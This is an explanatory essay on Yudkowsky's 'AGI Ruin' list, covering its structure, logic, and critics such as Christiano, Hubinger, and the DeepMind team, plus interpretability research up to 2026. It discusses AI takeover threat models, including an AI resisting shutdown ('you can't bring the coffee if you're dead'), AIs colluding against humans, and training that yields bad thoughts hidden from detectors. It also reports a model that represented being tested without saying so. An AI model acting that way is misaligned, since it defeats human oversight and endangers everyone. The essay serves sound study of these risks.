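# Yudkowsky's description of "AGI Ruin" as a poorly organized list of rants

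## What did Yudkowsky say about the form of "AGI Ruin"?

Eliezer Yudkowsky is an American writer and researcher on artificial intelligence (AI). He founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, and in 2009 he started LessWrong, a forum for discussing reasoning, decision-making and the dangers of AI. In June 2022 he published a long post there, *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* (the List). AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, an AI that can reason across domains at least as well as humans. The List's 43 numbered items give his reasons for expecting that an AGI built with anything like present methods will kill everyone on Earth.

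Yudkowsky opened "AGI Ruin" with several paragraphs of preamble before item 1. He apologized for the form of the piece, set out what readers had to accept beforehand and what he was not claiming, and described the kind of statement that would follow. People soon began using one phrase from the apology, "a poorly organized list of individual rants", as a label for the whole piece. *The Alignment Problem*, a summary posted by another LessWrong user in July 2022, opens by describing "AGI Ruin" in those words.

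### Why a list of rants

Yudkowsky began the preamble by saying that readers who already knew the basics could skip to Section B, where the technical difficulties of alignment begin. He then apologized, writing that he had tried several times to produce "a well-organized list of reasons why AGI will kill you" and had failed each time.

Yudkowsky attributed the poor organization to differences among his readers. They have different ideas about why AGI would be survivable, and each wants the point they consider obviously important addressed first. Some become "loudly upset" if he starts anywhere else. Any order therefore makes some readers wait. A reader who expects AI to stall at about the human level needs item 1, which describes how AlphaZero surpassed all human knowledge of Go after a day or so of playing against itself. One who thinks the world could simply decide not to build AGI needs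 item 4, and one who hopes to play several AIs off against one another needs item 35.

Yudkowsky had run into a version of this problem the previous November. The alignment researcher Rohin Shah drafted a summary of a debate between Yudkowsky and another researcher, Richard Ngo, and called one line of reasoning Yudkowsky's "main argument". Yudkowsky asked people to stop using that label unless he had used it himself. He explained that he had fitted his answers to Ngo's questions, and that he would have emphasized different points if the questions had been different.

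Yudkowsky gave up on finding a good order and published "AGI Ruin" poorly organized. He wrote that he was not particularly happy with the result, but "the alternative was publishing nothing, and publishing this seems marginally more dignified." Publishing nothing does seem to have been a real possibility. A draft was circulating privately by April 2022, and a LessWrong user who had read it was unsure then whether it would ever come out.

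"Dignified" has a special meaning here, which comes from Yudkowsky's post of 1 April 2022, "MIRI announces new 'Death With Dignity' strategy". *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, a reply by another user, summarizes that post in three claims: humanity is very likely doomed, because alignment is extremely hard and nobody has a workable plan; the right thing to do is to maximize the log odds of survival; and the way to do so is to adopt the mindset of "dying with dignity". The reply accepts the first two for the sake of argument but disputes the third, arguing that this mindset is depressing and saps motivation.

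Yudkowsky measured dignity in log odds of survival. If the probability of survival is *p*, the log odds are the logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*), measured in bits when the logarithm is base 2. Raising the chance of survival from 0.1% to 0.2% roughly doubles the odds and so adds about one bit, as does raising it from 50% to 67%. A tiny improvement in a nearly hopeless position can therefore count for as much as a large improvement in an even one. As an example, Yudkowsky credited one bit of dignity to a project that doubles humanity's chance of survival "from 0% to 0%", a joke about rounding.

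Given the date, readers wondered how much of the post was a joke. A colleague at MIRI answered, in a comment that Yudkowsky endorsed, that only the title and the reply to one of the questions at the end were April Fool's jokes and that the rest stated his views. Yudkowsky wrote in the post that humanity dies with slightly more dignity, meaning that it comes closer to surviving, if people can talk about the danger plainly, even though some who overhear may react badly. On that reading, "marginally more dignified" means that publishing an untidy list improves the odds of survival a little compared with a tidy list that never appears. Yudkowsky used similar wording in item 38 of the List, where he complained that researchers don't take on hard problems, on which they would probably fail, "just so the human species can die with marginally more dignity".

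### Three points before item 1

After the apology, Yudkowsky made three points about the subject as a whole. He numbered them −3, −2 and −1 to avoid reusing the numbers of the list items.

In point −3, Yudkowsky assumed that readers already understood two theses, orthogonality and instrumental convergence, and saw why both are true. Orthogonality is the thesis that an AI of any level of intelligence could have almost any goal, so great intelligence does not by itself make an AI kind. Instrumental convergence is the thesis that most goals give an agent reason to seek power, resources and its own survival. Item 23 illustrates this with the line "you can't bring the coffee if you're dead", meaning that a machine whose only goal is to fetch coffee still has a reason to resist being switched off.

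Yudkowsky did not argue for either thesis. Some people had told him to stop doing so because the readers who mattered already accepted both. He half agreed, since none of the major funders in effective altruism (a movement that tries to do the most good with its money and time) seemed to be visibly in denial about them. Anyone who did not know the two theses, or did not see why they hold, needed "a different introduction than this one". This matters for judging the form, because much of the case for danger depends on these two premises, and Yudkowsky deliberately left them out of the 43 items and told readers so.

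In point −2, Yudkowsky explained what he meant by alignment. The word generally means getting an AI to do what its makers intend, and people have attached demanding standards to it, such as mathematical proof of safety or perfect agreement with human values. Yudkowsky required neither of these, nor certainty. In the List, he asked only for an AGI that does not kill everyone. He would accept a powerful AGI that carried out one decisive engineering feat with less than a fifty percent chance of killing more than a billion people. "If there are any survivors, you solved alignment", he wrote. He added that nearly all of the difficulty is in getting the risk below near-certain extinction, and that anyone who managed that could probably bring it under 5% with slightly more effort.

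The low bar makes the thesis stronger, because failing a very easy test is worse than failing a hard one. It also blocks the common reply that critics of AI ask for perfection.

The demanding part of the test is that the AGI must be powerful enough to matter. It must be able to perform what item 6 calls a pivotal act, a single large action that stops anyone else from building an AGI that destroys the world. Yudkowsky's usual example is burning all GPUs, the chips on which developers train AI. He did not advocate doing this. He chose it as a mild overestimate of how much power the real act would take, and partly because he thought every pivotal act he knew of was too far outside acceptable opinion to propose in public. The example let him ask whether any given safety proposal could align a system able to do something that big. A harmless machine that does nothing useful fails the test, and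 he gave a sponge as an example of something "very passively safe".

In point −1, Yudkowsky denies that any of this is impossible in principle. He wrote that if we had a textbook from a hundred years in the future, containing all the simple ideas that turn out to work, we could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months. For readers who know machine learning, he also compared two activation functions, the sigmoid and the ReLU. An activation function is the simple formula that turns a unit's input into its output. A neural network learns by sending a correction signal backwards through its layers, and each layer multiplies the signal by the slope of its activation function. The sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that most early networks used, has a slope of at most one quarter. Leaving other factors aside, ten such layers shrink the signal to less than a millionth of its original size.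 The ReLU, max(*x*, 0), has a slope of 1 for every positive input, so it doesn't shrink the signal. It is simpler than the sigmoid and works better, but the field took decades to find and adopt it.

He worries that alignment is now at the sigmoid stage and that nobody will have decades to get past it. Item 3 defines the first critical try as the first time someone runs an AI able to kill everyone, after which no one can correct a mistake. Item 4 adds a deadline, because he expected five other developers to gain the power to destroy the world within about two years of the leading one. He thought ordinary science would solve alignment if people had a century and unlimited retries. The List is about what people are not on course to solve in time and on that first try.

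Some of the items sound stronger than this. In item 24, Yudkowsky called two broad approaches to alignment "unsolvable". According to point −1, this means unsolvable on the first attempt, and he said so in capitals about the first approach. Item 7 is harder to read this way. There he denied that any pivotal act is weak enough to be safe, and he did not suggest that a century of work would find one.

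### "True things", from his perspective

After these three points, Yudkowsky gave his most exact account of the form. He described the items as "different true things that could be said, to contradict various false things" that various people seem to believe about why AGI would be survivable, on the current path or on any other that we could easily switch to. Each item is meant to rebut a particular reason for hope.

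The sentence begins "Here, from my perspective", which presents the truth of the items as Yudkowsky's own judgment, though those words are easy to leave out when quoting it. In item 41 he goes further and admits that "some of my analysis is mistaken, though not necessarily in a hopeful direction". He was also cautious in describing the views he opposed, calling them false things that people "seem" to believe, without naming anyone.

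Yudkowsky used "rants" in an apology near the top of the preamble, where he was describing the list's arrangement and tone. "True things" comes at the end of the preamble, after the three numbered points, and refers to the content. Reading him as offering rants as truths joins two separate statements. The description "not a structured argument" is a reader's summary and does not appear in the preamble. A structured argument sets out numbered premises that together lead to a stated conclusion. The summary is fair but incomplete, because Yudkowsky regretted not having written a well-organized *list* and never said there that he had tried to write a proof and settled for rants. Readers could also consider the items individually, as the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz did that same month in *On AGI Ruin*, a post written largely to give his reactions to each point.

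### How the List is laid out

"AGI Ruin" is better organized than Yudkowsky's phrase "poorly organized" suggests. He divided the 43 items into three sections and split the middle one, which holds more than half of them, into four parts.

| Part | Items | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1–9 | Why the problem is lethal and why nobody can retreat to an easier one |
| B.1 | 10–15 | The leap from safe training conditions to dangerous use |
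| B.2 | 16–24 | Getting the intended goal into the system at all |
| B.3 | 25–33 | Seeing what an AI is thinking, and checking what it produces |
| B.4 | 34–36 | "Miscellaneous unworkable schemes" |
| C | 37–43 | The state of the AI safety field |

Section A comes close to a continuous argument. AI will not stop at the human level (item 1), and a sufficiently capable system could overpower humanity (2). Its builders get one critical try (3) and limited time (4). Building a weak, safe system does not help, because somebody else will build a strong one (5). The first builders therefore need to perform a pivotal act (6), which no weak system can do (7). The abilities a system learns for wanted tasks carry over to unwanted ones (8). So even a safe AGI has to run while capable of killing everyone, but designed not to (9).

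Section B opens with an imagined objector who compares today's methods of training AI to a genie that grants whatever its owner asks for. The wish is the loss function, the measure of error that training reduces. The objector asks why developers can't train a huge network on examples of agents behaving nicely and get a nice AGI. In reply, Yudkowsky argued in B.1 that developers must train the system in conditions where failure is survivable and then rely on it in conditions where failure is not. In B.2 he argued that training a system on a goal does not give the system that goal. He cited humans as a precedent, because evolution selected them for passing on their genes and they still invented contraception.

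The items in B.2 also build on one another. Items 17 and 19 both begin "More generally" and broaden the previous item. Item 21 states what Yudkowsky called the central result, that an AI's capabilities will generalize further than its alignment. Item 22 gives another reason for this and repeats the conclusion after a "Therefore". He also indicated how important some items are. He wrote in item 3 that most of the lethality "really and ultimately comes from" the need to succeed on the first critical try, and in item 16 that the problem it describes is enough on its own to rule out whole categories of naive proposals.

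The order is loosest towards the end. Section B.4 is openly a miscellany, covering bargains among superintelligences, schemes that set one AI to check another, and attempts to keep an AI in a sealed box. Section C opens with a second objector, who grants the problems but says that "lots of progress is being made on solving them, right?" Yudkowsky's answers concern people more than machines. He wrote that the field rewards work on problems where researchers can appear to succeed, that talent from other disciplines will not easily transfer, that there is no plan, and, in item 41, that nobody else had written such a list. These items best fit the word "rants". They bear on whether anyone will solve the problems in Sections A and B, but rejecting all of them would not undermine the technical items.

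## Why write rebuttals instead of one argument, and what can they establish?

Most items in the List are rebuttals, so readers with different hopes can each go straight to the item that addresses theirs. Mowshowitz defended the form partly for this reason. He thought getting the core message across would be a big win by itself, but that readers should also grasp as many individual points as possible, especially whichever one is keeping them from understanding.

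The drawback is that a rebuttal removes one reason for hope and does nothing for a reader whose hope rests elsewhere.

### A worked example

In a made-up example, two readers each give humanity a 50% chance of surviving AGI. Both see four possible routes to survival, at most one of which would work in any given future. They then read rebuttals of the first three.

| Route to survival | First reader | If fully convinced | If half convinced | Second reader | If fully convinced |
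|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI stalls near the human level | 20 | 0 | 10 | 2 | 0 |
| The world agrees not to build AGI | 15 | 0 | 7.5 | 2 | 0 |
| A weak, safe AI protects everyone | 10 | 0 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Several AIs keep one another in check | 5 | 5 | 5 | 45 | 45 |
| **Total chance of survival (%)** | **50** | **5** | **27.5** | **50** | **45** |

The same three rebuttals lower the first reader's estimate of the chance of survival by 45 percentage points and the second reader's by 5. If each rebuttal only half convinces the first reader, she still puts the chance of survival above one in four.

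The example assumes that the routes don't overlap. If two of them could both work in the same future, defeating one would leave that future safe. It also assumes that a defeated route's points all go to ruin. That is reasonable when the rebuttal shows that the same future ends badly, for example because a supposedly safe AI fails to protect anyone. It is less reasonable for the first route, in which AI stalls. A reader who learns that AI will not stall should drop those futures and spread their 20 points over everything that remains, including the other routes. If the first reader treated all three defeated routes this way, she would have 5 points of survival left against 50 of ruin, which is a 9% chance of survival instead of 5%.

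Finally, the example assumes that the four routes account for all of a reader's hope. If the first reader had started at 60%, with the extra ten points on a route that Yudkowsky never mentioned, she would have finished at 15%. She wouldn't need to name the route, since "somebody will think of something" is enough. Rebuttals cannot lower a reader's estimate of survival below the share she gives to unlisted routes. To conclude from a set of rebuttals that death is nearly certain, an author has to show either that the set covers every route or that ruin is the default, meaning that it happens unless something specific prevents it. Orthogonality and instrumental convergence, which Yudkowsky left out of the items, are part of the case for that default.

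Lawsen (2022), in *Thoughts on 'List of Lethalities'*, wrote that he often got stuck at more than 50% confidence in a conclusion but well short of certainty. People would then give him reasons to be above 50%, which didn't make him any more confident. He also thought that items 5 and 7 answered a weak version of a better plan, in which people align a somewhat superhuman AI and use its help on the next part of the problem. Rebutting the weak version doesn't change how likely a reader thinks the better plan is to work.

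### How items 3 to 7 depend on one another

The example treats each rebuttal as standing by itself, and many of the items do not. Items 3 to 7 show this best.

Item 3, on the first critical try, is by itself a good reason never to run an AI that could kill everyone. Item 4 removes that option with its two-year deadline, which Yudkowsky based on the spread of GPUs and the steady publication of better algorithms. He wrote that if every powerful actor held back, this would only delay the deadline, unless hardware and software progress both stopped completely across the whole Earth. He added that either a deadline with unlimited safe retries or a single try with unlimited time would threaten humanity by historical standards.

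The argument against settling for a weak system (item 5) depends on the claim in item 4 that other developers will catch up. For the same reason, the first builders need the pivotal act described in item 6. According to item 7, a weak AI could not perform one, so they have to run a dangerous AI, and running it is the critical try of item 3.

The argument depends mostly on item 4. If the world could hold off on building AGI for fifty years, there would be no reason for item 5 and no urgent need for a pivotal act. Item 7 might still be true, but it would hardly matter. Item 3 would still hold, though people could prepare for the critical try without rushing.

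This changes how a reader should combine the items' probabilities. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that three rebuttals are each 80% likely to be sound. If they are independent, the chance that all three are unsound is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%. If all three are sound exactly when item 4 is true, and item 4 is 80% likely to be true, that chance is 20%. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky indicated some of these links with an occasional "because", but he did not set them out systematically.

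### Mowshowitz's ten claims

Mowshowitz called the List excellent, and said it would be even better if Yudkowsky had organized it more logically and pointed out which items depend on which. While commenting on item 6, he said that he had already skipped ahead to it several times and would probably have changed the order.

He did not want Yudkowsky to take the rants out. "The rants contain data", he wrote, because they reveal Yudkowsky's state of mind and his assessment of the situation, and a calm version would mislead readers about both. He also told readers to model the world as one that really is forcing Yudkowsky to talk like this. Tone is good evidence of what an author believes, so the claim about Yudkowsky's state of mind is sound. The claim about the world is weaker, because someone who had wrongly despaired would rant in much the same way. The tone is evidence about the world only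 to the extent that Yudkowsky's judgment is already trustworthy.

To resolve the conflict between tone and order, Mowshowitz proposed that someone other than Yudkowsky write a second version alongside the original, properly organized and free of ranting, for occasions that call for one. He made a start himself, although he does not work in AI safety and wrote his post only because anonymous sponsors paid for his time. He tried to recover the model of the world that had generated Yudkowsky's points and set it out in ten claims.

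| | Claim, in brief | Mowshowitz's view |
|---|---|---|
| M1 | A powerful, unsafe AGI quickly kills everyone, and there is no second chance | Agrees |
| M2 | The only known pivotal acts require a powerful AGI | Mostly agrees, but hopes for an undiscovered path |
| M3 | AGI comes roughly on schedule unless a pivotal act stops it, and five more groups can build it within two years of the first | Least convinced |
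| M4 | Safety methods that work on weak AGIs fail on powerful ones | Agrees |
| M5 | Most safety ideas and most safety work do nothing to make a powerful AGI safe | Agrees |
| M6 | There is no useful plan, and nobody but Yudkowsky seems able to explain the problems | Mostly agrees, but thinks there may be other valuable people |
| M7 | Most attempts at safety end up advancing AI's capabilities, and the whole effort has done net harm | Agrees |
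| M8 | Nobody knows what is going on inside these systems, and such knowledge would break down once developers used it in training | Mostly agrees, but does not feel able to rule out progress |
| M9 | People could solve the problem if they had time and could survive failures, and they have neither | Agrees |
| M10 | Therefore, doom | Agrees that it follows from M1 to M9 |

M7 is Mowshowitz's own addition. He said that Yudkowsky never states it but that it follows from the rest and seems centrally important.

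His doubts about M3 are doubts about item 4. He questioned whether steady progress in algorithms and hardware is sure to produce AGI, or whether some hard step or secret could give one group a long lead. He granted that rival teams often finish close together, as they recently did with programs that generate images from text. But he also pointed to ideas that anyone could have had and nobody did for years, and to inventors who tried to tell everyone about an innovation and found no one interested. He suspected that Yudkowsky was counting on thieves to spread the leader's code, and doubted they would be competent enough to pick the right code and use it.

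On item 7, he suggested that people might manage a pivotal act without an AGI's help. Anyone with a workable idea would have good reason to keep it secret, so the lack of public proposals is only weak evidence that none exists.

Putting the claims in order makes it easier to see how doubting one affects the others. M9 is the claim that time is short, and M3 is the reason for it, so Mowshowitz's full agreement with M9 is in tension with his doubts about M3. He replied in effect that there is still some time limit, even if it is longer than Yudkowsky thinks. He concluded that the probability of doom is "highly unacceptable" even if all his optimistic doubts prove right, and that those doubts mostly don't change what people need to do. This conclusion is much milder than M10, and most of the difference comes from a single claim.

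### What numbered items made possible

Yudkowsky numbered his items, so readers could say exactly which ones they disagreed with. In August 2022, eight members of the alignment team at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, published their views on all 43 items in *DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments*. They rated each item "agree", "mostly agree", "unclear", "mostly disagree" or "disagree". They spoke for themselves rather than for DeepMind.

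The respondents agreed most with items 1, 2, 8, 14, 16, 18, 23, 28 and 36, and disagreed most with 6, 24, 39 and 42. The team listed sixteen more as the most controversial among its members, including 4, 5 and 7. The respondents largely accepted that AI will pass the human level (item 1), that a capable enough system could easily take over (2), and that its abilities will spread to unwanted tasks (8). They disagreed with Yudkowsky, and with one another, over what people can do about it.

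Several respondents thought cooperation could at least buy time. One considered it feasible among Western AI laboratories and thought that might be enough. On item 6, the team agreed that something has to end the period of acute risk, but rejected the idea of a few actors ending it with one sudden, unilateral act. One respondent thought an AGI would do more good by helping people explain the risks and bring in stronger restrictions.

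Some of the comments confirm that the items depend on each other. One respondent agreed with item 5 "assuming #4", and agreement with items 8 and 9 was conditional on item 5. Another thought item 11 seemed like an instance of item 7. Lawsen, who borrowed the team's format for his own reactions, called item 9 "just a restatement of 7". The team sorted each row of ratings from agree to disagree, so a column does not correspond to a person. Readers can see that opinion split on items 4, 5 and 7, but not whether the same people doubted all three.

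The team itself pointed out a more serious flaw. Respondents often accepted an item as stated but disagreed about how much it adds to the risk, and many of these mixed views became ratings near the middle of the scale. The team concluded that it should have collected two scores, one for the statement and one for its implications. The two scores could differ widely. Rohin Shah, now head of AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, told the interviewer Robert Wiblin that many arguments suggest AI could end up with goals very different from humanity's, enough to make the danger plausible and worth a lot of effort. But he knew of no particularly compelling argument that this happens by default. Someone with that view could agree with many of the List's items and still reject its conclusion.

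The survey's organizer later added a note saying that progress on AI governance had made them somewhat more optimistic about global cooperation. That optimism is relevant to item 4 but not, for example, to item 16, which concerns how training shapes an AI's goals.

### Items 25 and 26 four years later

Item 25 is the easiest to check against later events because it is a claim about what people knew in 2022. Yudkowsky wrote that "we've got no idea what's actually going on inside the giant inscrutable matrices" of numbers that make up a neural network. Interpretability research tries to find out by studying those numbers. In August 2022 Lawsen agreed with the item, and the DeepMind respondents who commented on it mostly agreed too, though some expected understanding to improve.

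Methods for interpreting language models have improved. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., May 2026) describes a way to translate a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text, into readable English. One copy of the model writes a description of a set of activations, and another tries to rebuild the activations from it alone. Training rewards the pair for rebuilding them accurately. The researchers, who work at the AI company Anthropic, used the method to audit the company's model Claude Opus 4.6 before release. They found cases in which the model internally represented that it was being tested but its output did not mention this. Because the training does not directly reward descriptions for being faithful, they checked these findings with independent methods.

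Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, improved a different tool, the Jacobian lens, which reads out the concepts a model represents at its middle layers. A Jacobian is a table of how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. The original lens averages these tables over many positions in a text, but noise from some positions spoils the average. The new version groups similar activations, fits a separate table to each group, and learns to discard groups that give poor readings. It identifies the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning more reliably.

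"No idea" is therefore no longer true. But researchers are still far from a complete account of how these networks work, and two leading teams have stopped making it their main goal. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) reported that their team at Google DeepMind had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems where it could measure progress. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, published on 3 December 2026, Lindsey (2026) announced a similar change at Anthropic, towards work likely to help safety within about 18 months. Anthropic already runs monitors based on tools that turn internal activity into text, but the team does not consider them reliable enough to be a main safeguard.

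Lindsey noted that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. As models do more of their thinking without writing it out, developers have to understand more of the models' internals to follow that thinking as well as they did before.

Yudkowsky also put a stricter version of the claim on Manifold, a site where people bet on future events. His question is titled *By the end of 2026, will we have transparency into any useful internal pattern*, and he judges the answer. To count, a pattern inside a language model must have a meaning that would have been unfamiliar to AI and cognitive science in 2006. Finding where a model stores the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in France would not count, because programmers could already represent facts like that by hand. He wanted insight into the thinking that lets language models do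 what older AI could not, such as invent new jokes. Traders put the chance of a yes at 26% in May 2026. An unspoken belief about being tested would probably not qualify, since that idea was already familiar in 2006. The wording of item 25 is out of date, but a narrower claim behind it may hold.

None of this settles item 26, where Yudkowsky argued that even if people could see what an AI was thinking, this would not save them. They could know that a medium-strength system was planning to kill everyone and still not know how to build a stronger system that wasn't. Better interpretability makes this item more relevant, because it brings the situation he imagined closer.

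The DeepMind respondents who commented on item 26 all mostly agreed with it. One hoped that developers would use interpretability to supervise training, so that the murderous medium-strength system is never built. Lawsen accepted that interpretability is not enough, but called the item the worst on the List up to that point, by some margin. He thought no sensible person planned to build a system, discover that it was misaligned and then wait for a competitor to build another. He distinguished intervening on a finished model from intervening on its training, and felt that most of Yudkowsky's objections about interpretability applied to finished models. Lindsey's team now works partly on training, by tracing the causes of unwanted behavior and trying to predict how training will shape later models. If that work lets developers remove a bad goal instead of just detecting it, item 26 will be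 much weaker.

Detection alone might also achieve more than Yudkowsky allowed. One DeepMind respondent thought proof of a prototype trying to kill people would dramatically change the debate among governments and AI companies. Lawsen thought such proof would make it reasonable to hope for an agreement to stop capabilities research, although he considered that hope ridiculous in the world of 2022. Whether they are right depends on how people would respond to the proof, and Yudkowsky is pessimistic about that in item 4.

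## What faults have critics found in the form, and what are the replies?

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who then ran the Alignment Research Center, answered *AGI Ruin* in June 2022 with *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*. He began by saying that he had written it "in the same rambling style", then listed 19 agreements and 27 disagreements. He agreed on substantial points, including that powerful AI had a good chance of deliberately and permanently taking control from humanity, that many alignment projects made no progress on the key difficulties, and that no current plan was likely to work without a lot of revision. Many of his disagreements concerned the way Yudkowsky argues.

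### Conclusions that go beyond the arguments

Christiano thought Yudkowsky made many good points and gave fairly clear reasons for them, but objected that Yudkowsky "makes confident assertions that are much stronger than anything suggested by actual argument". He also saw little new evidence in the List. He argued that if Yudkowsky's confidence comes from intuitions that the last twenty years have borne out, Yudkowsky should be able to make better predictions than other people, and he offered to make rival predictions on any question Yudkowsky chose. Otherwise, the case has to rest on arguments that others can examine.

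Much of the criticism concerns one inference. Christiano thought Yudkowsky often showed that a technique does not solve alignment right away, and then concluded that research on it won't help. For example, supporters of using interpretability tools during training claim only that some version will work, and future researchers will get to choose the version. To refute that claim, Yudkowsky needs a reason that applies to every version, not just an example of one that fails.

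Yudkowsky relies on the same logic when the planner is an AI. In item 2 of *AGI Ruin*, he described an AI that orders proteins by email and has someone mix them to start building a lethal nanotechnology. When readers doubted the nanotechnology, his defenders replied that a superintelligence needs only to find some plan that is at least as dangerous. Christiano agreed with Yudkowsky's open-mindedness about what future AIs might find, but thought he was wrong to be much less open-minded about what future researchers might find.

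Some items do offer general reasons. Item 27 covers every scheme that trains an AI against a detector of bad thoughts. Yudkowsky says such training partly produces better thoughts and partly produces bad thoughts that the detector misses, but he does not say how large each part is. He therefore identifies a problem with every such scheme without showing that it always makes the scheme fail.

Christiano also accused Yudkowsky of conflating two claims about the first critical try. Christiano accepts that people must get alignment right on that try, but rejects the claim that they can't learn anything useful from experiments beforehand. Yudkowsky did distinguish these claims in the List. In item 3, he wrote that people "can gather all sorts of information beforehand" from weaker systems. In item 13, he wrote that for this to be enough, they must foresee the problems that will appear later, reproduce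 them early, and find solutions that still work on the dangerous system. So the two actually disagree about how much people can learn from early experiments.

The accusation is more convincing against item 35, on playing AIs off against one another. Christiano pointed out that Yudkowsky's position requires both that AIs be inclined to cooperate with each other against humans and that developers be unable to train them to be useful critics of one another despite that inclination. If the two claims were independent and each 70% likely, the position would be only 49% likely. Christiano complained that jumping between them hides the structure of the argument, but added that he might be misreading the item, which could be a response to "random things people say on the internet". Yudkowsky rarely names the people he is rebutting, so even an expert reader can't always tell which proposal he has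 in mind.

A LessWrong user reviewing the List in 2026 made a similar complaint, calling item 12 "a weakly true statement" that Yudkowsky used "by sleight of hand" to support a broader and false one. The item says that operating at a high level of intelligence is very different from operating at a lower one. The critic argued that nobody needs the alignment methods for GPT-3 to work on GPT-5.4, because developers only have to handle the small step from each model to the next. A defender answered that item 12 states a basic point on which others build, and that small steps offer no protection if an AI can act before its developers have updated their defences. If the defender is right, the weakness of the item's claim is not a flaw, though Yudkowsky did not label the item as a foundation.

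Christiano admitted that his own disagreements are "mostly stated without argument". The lack of argument matters less for him than for Yudkowsky, because he usually argued for uncertainty, and it takes less to show that a question is open than to show that the answer is nearly certain. One later reviewer praised his post as evidence that "just stating your beliefs" can be useful even without much justification. That is also a fair defence of the List for readers who want to know what Yudkowsky believes, but not for those who want to know whether to share his confidence.

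### The missing starting point

One commenter objected that Yudkowsky assumes an AGI would try to kill everyone without specifically arguing for it. The commenter cited passages that abruptly conclude that people will die, such as item 20, where Yudkowsky wrote that an AI that perfectly learns and maximizes the rewards its human operators assign will kill them. The commenter responded with three question marks and proposed adding two points to the preamble, one explaining why unaligned superintelligences tend to kill everyone and another explaining why the obvious remedies fail.

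Yudkowsky had answered this in advance by requiring readers to know orthogonality and instrumental convergence already. Another commenter, who had first heard of instrumental convergence that day and quickly saw why it would endanger humans, thought the requirement reasonable. Instrumental convergence also explains the death in item 20, because an AI that cares only about its reward has a reason to take control of whatever produces the reward and to remove anyone who might take that control back.

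The two theses describe what an AI with goals would do, but leave open whether developers will build AIs with goals of the relevant kind. A third commenter accepted versions of both theses but doubted that they would apply to real systems, because he or she thought that the power of modern AI came from recognizing patterns and that agency was a separate part that developers could leave out. AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players, could become far better at Go and would still have no goals outside the game. Someone else replied that an AI needs agency to discover new concepts, because it has to choose what to investigate.

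Companies have since turned language models into agents, such as Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code, so the hope that developers would avoid building agents has failed. Researchers still disagree about whether these agents have lasting goals about the outside world. So a reader can meet both of Yudkowsky's prerequisites and still lack a premise that his conclusion needs.

### Who else could have written it?

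In item 39, Yudkowsky wrote that he had worked out these problems "using the null string as input", meaning without anyone having to persuade him. He found it hard to feel hopeful about researchers who had waited for somebody else's argument. In item 41 he applied the same test to the list itself, writing that what makes someone his peer is "the ability to spontaneously write it from scratch without anybody else prompting you", which apparently nobody else had done.

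The alignment researcher Evan Hubinger called this "a ridiculously unfair criticism". He argued that every overview of the field reflects its author's view of what matters, so nobody else would ever have produced the same selection. He was still confident that he, Christiano, Richard Ngo or Scott Garrabrant had already written about every core technical idea in the list. He matched nearly all of items 1 to 36 to earlier work, setting aside a few as answers to particular bad plans. He then checked his matches by picking three items at random and quoting the earlier text for each.

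A defender of Yudkowsky compared the quotations with the items. The match for item 14 was close. For item 15, Hubinger had quoted Ngo on why AI might improve very fast, but Yudkowsky's point was that fast improvement could break many safety properties at once. The defender accepted both matches but thought the one for item 32 was very poor. In that item, Yudkowsky claimed that an AI able to imitate human thought very well would have to contain dangerous thinking of its own, while Hubinger's passage was about whether imitation could compete with other kinds of training. Three items are too few to judge the rest by, but the comparison shows how much the charge of unoriginality depends on what counts as the same idea.

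Another defender conceded that little in the List was unpublished, but valued it for putting everything in one short place and said Yudkowsky's real complaint was that nobody else was discovering new difficulties to add. Yudkowsky invited Hubinger to name some that his "disorganized list" had left out, and Hubinger gave five off the top of his head. One used Rice's theorem, the result that no general procedure can decide any non-trivial question about program behavior for every program. Hubinger concluded that interpretability tools can't, in general, select models for a particular behavior, though they might check for an internal property that guarantees it. Yudkowsky urged him to turn the five into a full post, but said he had been trying to list more central problems.

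Yudkowsky also conceded a little on item 39. After a commenter pointed out that Yudkowsky's account of his youth didn't fit the "null string", he changed it to a nearly empty string of uncommon social inputs. He agreed that the writers Hans Moravec, Eric Drexler, Ed Regis, Vernor Vinge and Max More could count as people who had told him the subject was important.

Christiano rejected the test itself. He thought the List was mostly rhetoric or teaching, and saw no reason why other researchers should have made writing one a priority. He said that ARC's report on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI to report what it knows, describes at least ten difficulties that are as serious as the twenty or so technical ones in the List. He estimated that about half overlap with the List's. One shared difficulty is that an AI that learns from human judgments also learns their errors,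 as in item 20. Another difficulty, with no clear counterpart in the List, arises when developers try to encourage honesty by penalizing slow computation. If the AI spends most of its time searching for a strategy, it can save time by settling for one that is quick to find, even if that strategy is slow to run.

Other commenters agreed about priorities, and one suggested that several people could have written such a document but thought they had better things to do. A mathematics graduate student who was moving into alignment compared item 39 to telling climate researchers that they can't contribute unless they discovered climate change themselves.

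The reply about priorities is convincing, and Yudkowsky's own words support it. In item 41 of *AGI Ruin*, he wrote that he had had other things to do than write the List "for the last five years or so". He could have written it during those years and didn't, so failing to write it is weak evidence that a person can't. The test also stopped working once he published, since anything others write on the subject now might count as prompted. Earlier work is the only fair evidence left, so Hubinger's matches matter even if some are loose.

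### Tone

Section C contains most of the passages that offended people. In item 42, Yudkowsky wrote that every candidate plan fails as soon as he points out its "giant visible gaping holes", and that most organizations have no plan because he hasn't taken the time to yell at them. One commenter, who admired him for building the field, called most of the post good but wrote that it was counterproductive to insult people who might help and to demand that they acknowledge Yudkowsky was smarter than they were.

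Yudkowsky answered that he didn't know how else to convey how bad things were. He had spent years being more polite and less personal, and people had nodded along and gone on with their lives. He expected bluntness to fail too, but thought it "more dignified if you fail in different ways instead of the same way".

The form worked for some readers. One told Yudkowsky that his dropping the niceness had led them to make different decisions about their life. Another described his harsh writing over the years, including the "Death With Dignity" post, as a series of shocks that had changed how they lived. A third trusted him more because he clearly wasn't trying to look professional.

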